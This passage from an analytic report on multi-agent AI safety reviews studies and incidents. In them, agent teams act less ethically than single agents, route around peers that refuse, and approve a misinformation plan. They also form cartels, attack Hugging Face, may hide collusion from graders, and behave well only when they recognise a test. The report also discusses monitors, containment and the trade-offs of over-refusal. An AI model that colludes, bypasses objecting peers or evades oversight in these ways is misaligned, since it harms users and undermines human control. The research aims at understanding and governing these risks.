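The definition of an incorrigible group is broad. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two national cyber-defence systems that get 6 each if both wait for approval and 3 each if both act at once. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the group counts as incorrigible. Yet each system would wait if it thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that the other would wait. The model describes the agents' incentives but leaves out communication and the habits that language models acquire in training. It also assumes that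 the agents decide at the same moment.

### Teams that behaved less ethically than one agent

Experiments provide more direct evidence about language models. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. The agents in each team had different roles and a common goal.

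Ten of the twelve tasks were to write a business proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. A language model scored each proposal for business value and for ethics, defined as following the principles on which Anthropic trains Claude. The other two tasks were to write software that recommended news articles and software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

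With Claude Opus 4.1, teams had higher business scores but lower ethics scores. On the proposals, single agents scored 2.9 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received top marks, but without refusals the gap was still 2.3 points. Crowdworkers, who were not ethicists, also rated 74 proposals without knowing who had produced them. They gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 and teams 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1.

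A team can carry on when some members refuse. In the consultancy, agents stopped emailing colleagues that refused to take part or raised ethical concerns. Suppose each agent would refuse a task 80% of the time, independently of the others, and a team needs only one willing member. A team of five would then go ahead 67% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent.

Dividing the work also narrowed what each agent considered. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those that only searched the web or made financial projections did not. Having agents review each other's work helped little. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a way to maximise misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself but approved the plan without comment.

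Shen and colleagues then repeated the comparison using the newer Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on an ethics scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared in two settings and did not change in the third. Even there, both scored 0.21 higher with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1, so a team using the newer model scored about 0.07 higher than a single agent using the older one.

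Claude Sonnet 4 also showed a large gap, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini did not show a consistent one. Single agents using GPT-4.1 already had low ethics scores, and teams using GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics, and they claim only that such gaps exist in realistic settings. Their results therefore support the argument about testing, but don't show that groups usually behave worse than their members.

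The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that, in the July 2026 incident described earlier, agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated attacked Hugging Face together. It is unclear how well-behaved these agents were individually, because OpenAI was using models with weakened refusals, according to Anderson.

### Will better models coordinate better?

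Many coordination failures are mistakes, and better models should make fewer of them. An agent that fails to share a decisive fact, or to consider that a rival might be a colleague, can improve without new incentives. More capable agents should also be better at predicting one another and finding agreements that suit everyone. If this view is right, failures should decline with each generation of models, even if the rules and incentives stay the same.

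Several results fit this prediction. Newer Claude models merged more of their code. Groups running on Mythos 5 did far better on hidden-profile tasks, and nearly all of that model's turf wars ended in a truce. Opus 4.5 closed most of the ethics gap in two of three settings.

Anthropic also found that capable agents could work together on a large search. It asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum and peer review. Agents running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Agents that worked separately found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because about half of the flaws it found were in parts of the code that the separate agents had not been told to search. Where both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. The task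 was also easy to divide among agents, because a flaw missed by one agent does not undermine another's work.

Other results count against the prediction. OpenAI's o3 helped its peers less than the weaker o3-mini did, and Johnson's more sophisticated agents overloaded scarce resources more often, although they ran on tiny models. The cartels in Vending-Bench Arena raise a different problem for this view. Their members coordinate well at customers' expense, so better coordination could make the outcome worse.

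### Do incentives and institutions decide the outcome?

Another view is that model quality matters little because incentives and institutions determine what happens. A Nash equilibrium depends on the payoffs, and a more capable agent may just reach it sooner. AI agents also lack the courts and reputations that help keep people honest.

If this view is right, a model's behavior should change when the rules do, and different models should behave alike under the same rules. The evidence for the first prediction is strong. Tewolde and colleagues' agents scored much higher when they could make enforceable contracts, and a profit goal and a private channel were enough for Anthropic's seller agents to start colluding. In the off-switch game, too, changing how the values of two actions combine can make the same agents stop waiting for approval.

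The second part holds up much worse. Every model in Anthropic's turf war had the same incentives, but truces were far more common with Mythos 5 than with two older models. Gemini also preserved a shared energy reserve much better when it reasoned more. Shen and colleagues tried 90 ways of organising their consultancy, varying its size, roles, hierarchy and who could email whom. These choices made little difference, but switching to a newer model removed most of the ethics gap.

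Anthropic combines the two views. It blames the worst turf wars on models that failed to consider others' goals, but it also argues that neither intelligence nor good individual behaviour automatically produces coordination, and that agents need new institutions.

### Are these familiar engineering faults?

Engineers have long dealt with components that work correctly on their own but fail together. SiliconANGLE describes a 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud service that involved two automated systems, each doing its job. One was slow to apply an older configuration, while the other applied a newer one and began to clean up. The slow system then overwrote the newer configuration just as the cleanup removed it.

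Established methods can limit such faults. Engineers can release changes in stages, freeze changes at risky times, and limit how much any one failure can affect. Security specialists can give each program only the authority it needs. If AI agents fail in the same ways, their failures should follow known patterns, and standard controls should work whatever model the agents use.

Some of the evidence fits this view closely. ServiceNow's agents misused an administrator's authority, much as the compiler Hardy described had misused Tymshare's. Rewritten workflow controls kept Ma and colleagues' agents within the compensation cap in all 20 test runs.

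But controls on timing and permissions would not stop a cartel or catch the misinformation plan in Shen and colleagues' news task, which passed review without any error. Prompt injection is also a problem, because engineers can limit its damage more easily than they can prevent it.

Speed is another difficulty. The SiliconANGLE article argues that the usual precautions still apply but that agents act too fast for engineers to coordinate these precautions, so companies need to see how one agent's action triggers another's. Its author works for Cisco, which sells monitoring software, but the point about time is reasonable, because a change freeze that people agree on in a meeting cannot stop two agents that undo each other's work every few seconds.

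### The trade-off in training

Training agents to behave well in groups can correct one fault and cause another. An agent that defers to its peers is easy to work with, but it may also join them in a cartel or an attack. Training it to resist its peers makes it harder to recruit, but it may then treat a colleague with different instructions as an enemy.

Anderson describes how different kinds of training could make agents more deferential or more exploitative. Developers already train agents to work under an orchestrator, and OpenAI believes this made its agents more willing to defer to one another. Training agents to compete may instead teach them to exploit others and hold on to their own goals, which could also make them less willing to accept human correction. If developers reward each agent for its share of a joint result, agents may claim credit for others' work or hide their own work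 so that others can't claim credit for it. Apart from OpenAI's view of its own agents, these claims are mostly predictions.

Claude Opus 4.8 provides the clearest evidence of a trade-off. After Anthropic removed some business and adversarial training, the model behaved better in Vending-Bench but lost far more money to fraudulent suppliers.

The trade-off is unavoidable only if agents treat all peers alike. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests from peers, 90 of them legitimate and 10 harmful. If it accepts 90% of each kind, it accepts 81 legitimate requests and 9 harmful ones. If training makes it more suspicious and it accepts only 30% of each, those numbers fall to 27 and 3. It does less harm but refuses most of the useful work. If it could tell the requests apart well enough to accept 90% of the legitimate ones and 10% of the harmful ones, it would accept 81 legitimate requests and 1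 harmful one.

Anthropic's results suggest that models can become harder to deceive without becoming less likely to use what other agents tell them. Mythos 5 resisted the lying scout better than the Sonnet models did, and its groups were much better at using a fact that only one member knew.

Penalising bad behaviour during training does not fully solve the problem either. Anderson warns that if collusion still earns a high reward, an AI grader that penalises visible collusion may teach agents to hide it. Developers would have to change the task so that honest behaviour earns at least as much reward as collusion.

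### Identifiers, joint tests and containment

In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* set out proposals from a workshop the foundation held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Forty experts took part, according to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). The foundation also employs Anderson and Hammond, so much of the case for treating groups of agents as a separate problem comes from one organisation.

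The memo calls for standard agent identifiers and registries of models, so that people can trace an action to whoever is responsible for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already assessed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, along with their implications for privacy and the concentration of power. AI Frontiers describes another workshop, held in August 2026, that also proposed identifiers and public reports on how models behave after release.

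Identifiers would help most where anonymity prevents cooperation. With them, agents could refuse to deal with a known free-rider, and a service could enforce a quota for each operator. But identifiers would not expose a hijacked agent or an operator that can easily obtain many identifiers, and they would not stop a cartel whose members already know one another.

Multi-agent tests address the gap in current testing most directly. The memo recommends testing how agents behave when they interact with other systems, and looking for conflict, collusion and adversarial influence. These tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out. The 30 products in the AI Agent Index alone make 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, and varying the task or prompt wording adds many more cases. Testers will have to focus on combinations that are common or could do serious harm. Some agents also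 recognise that they are in a simulation, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

The memo also proposes continuous monitoring and automated containment that can keep up with AI systems. Monitors would have to examine agents together, because the hackers' method is to split a campaign into parts that each look harmless. False alarms could be a serious problem. If a monitor checked 10,000 exchanges a day, one of them harmful, and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 100 false alarms daily. If each alarm automatically shut down every agent involved, operators would soon turn the system off. Slowing the agents down or suspending a single permission would be easier to tolerate.

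A company can contain its own agents, but containing agents across companies requires those companies to agree on who may pause whose agents. The memo's summary does not settle this. The foundation held a follow-up seminar in September, partly to discuss who should carry out each proposal.

Operators may also be slow to adopt these measures voluntarily. Each would pay for its own identifiers and tests, while much of the benefit would go to others, so adoption is a social dilemma. The memo's proposals on liability, insurance and procurement could encourage adoption. For example, a government could refuse to buy agents that lack an identifier or have never been through a joint test.
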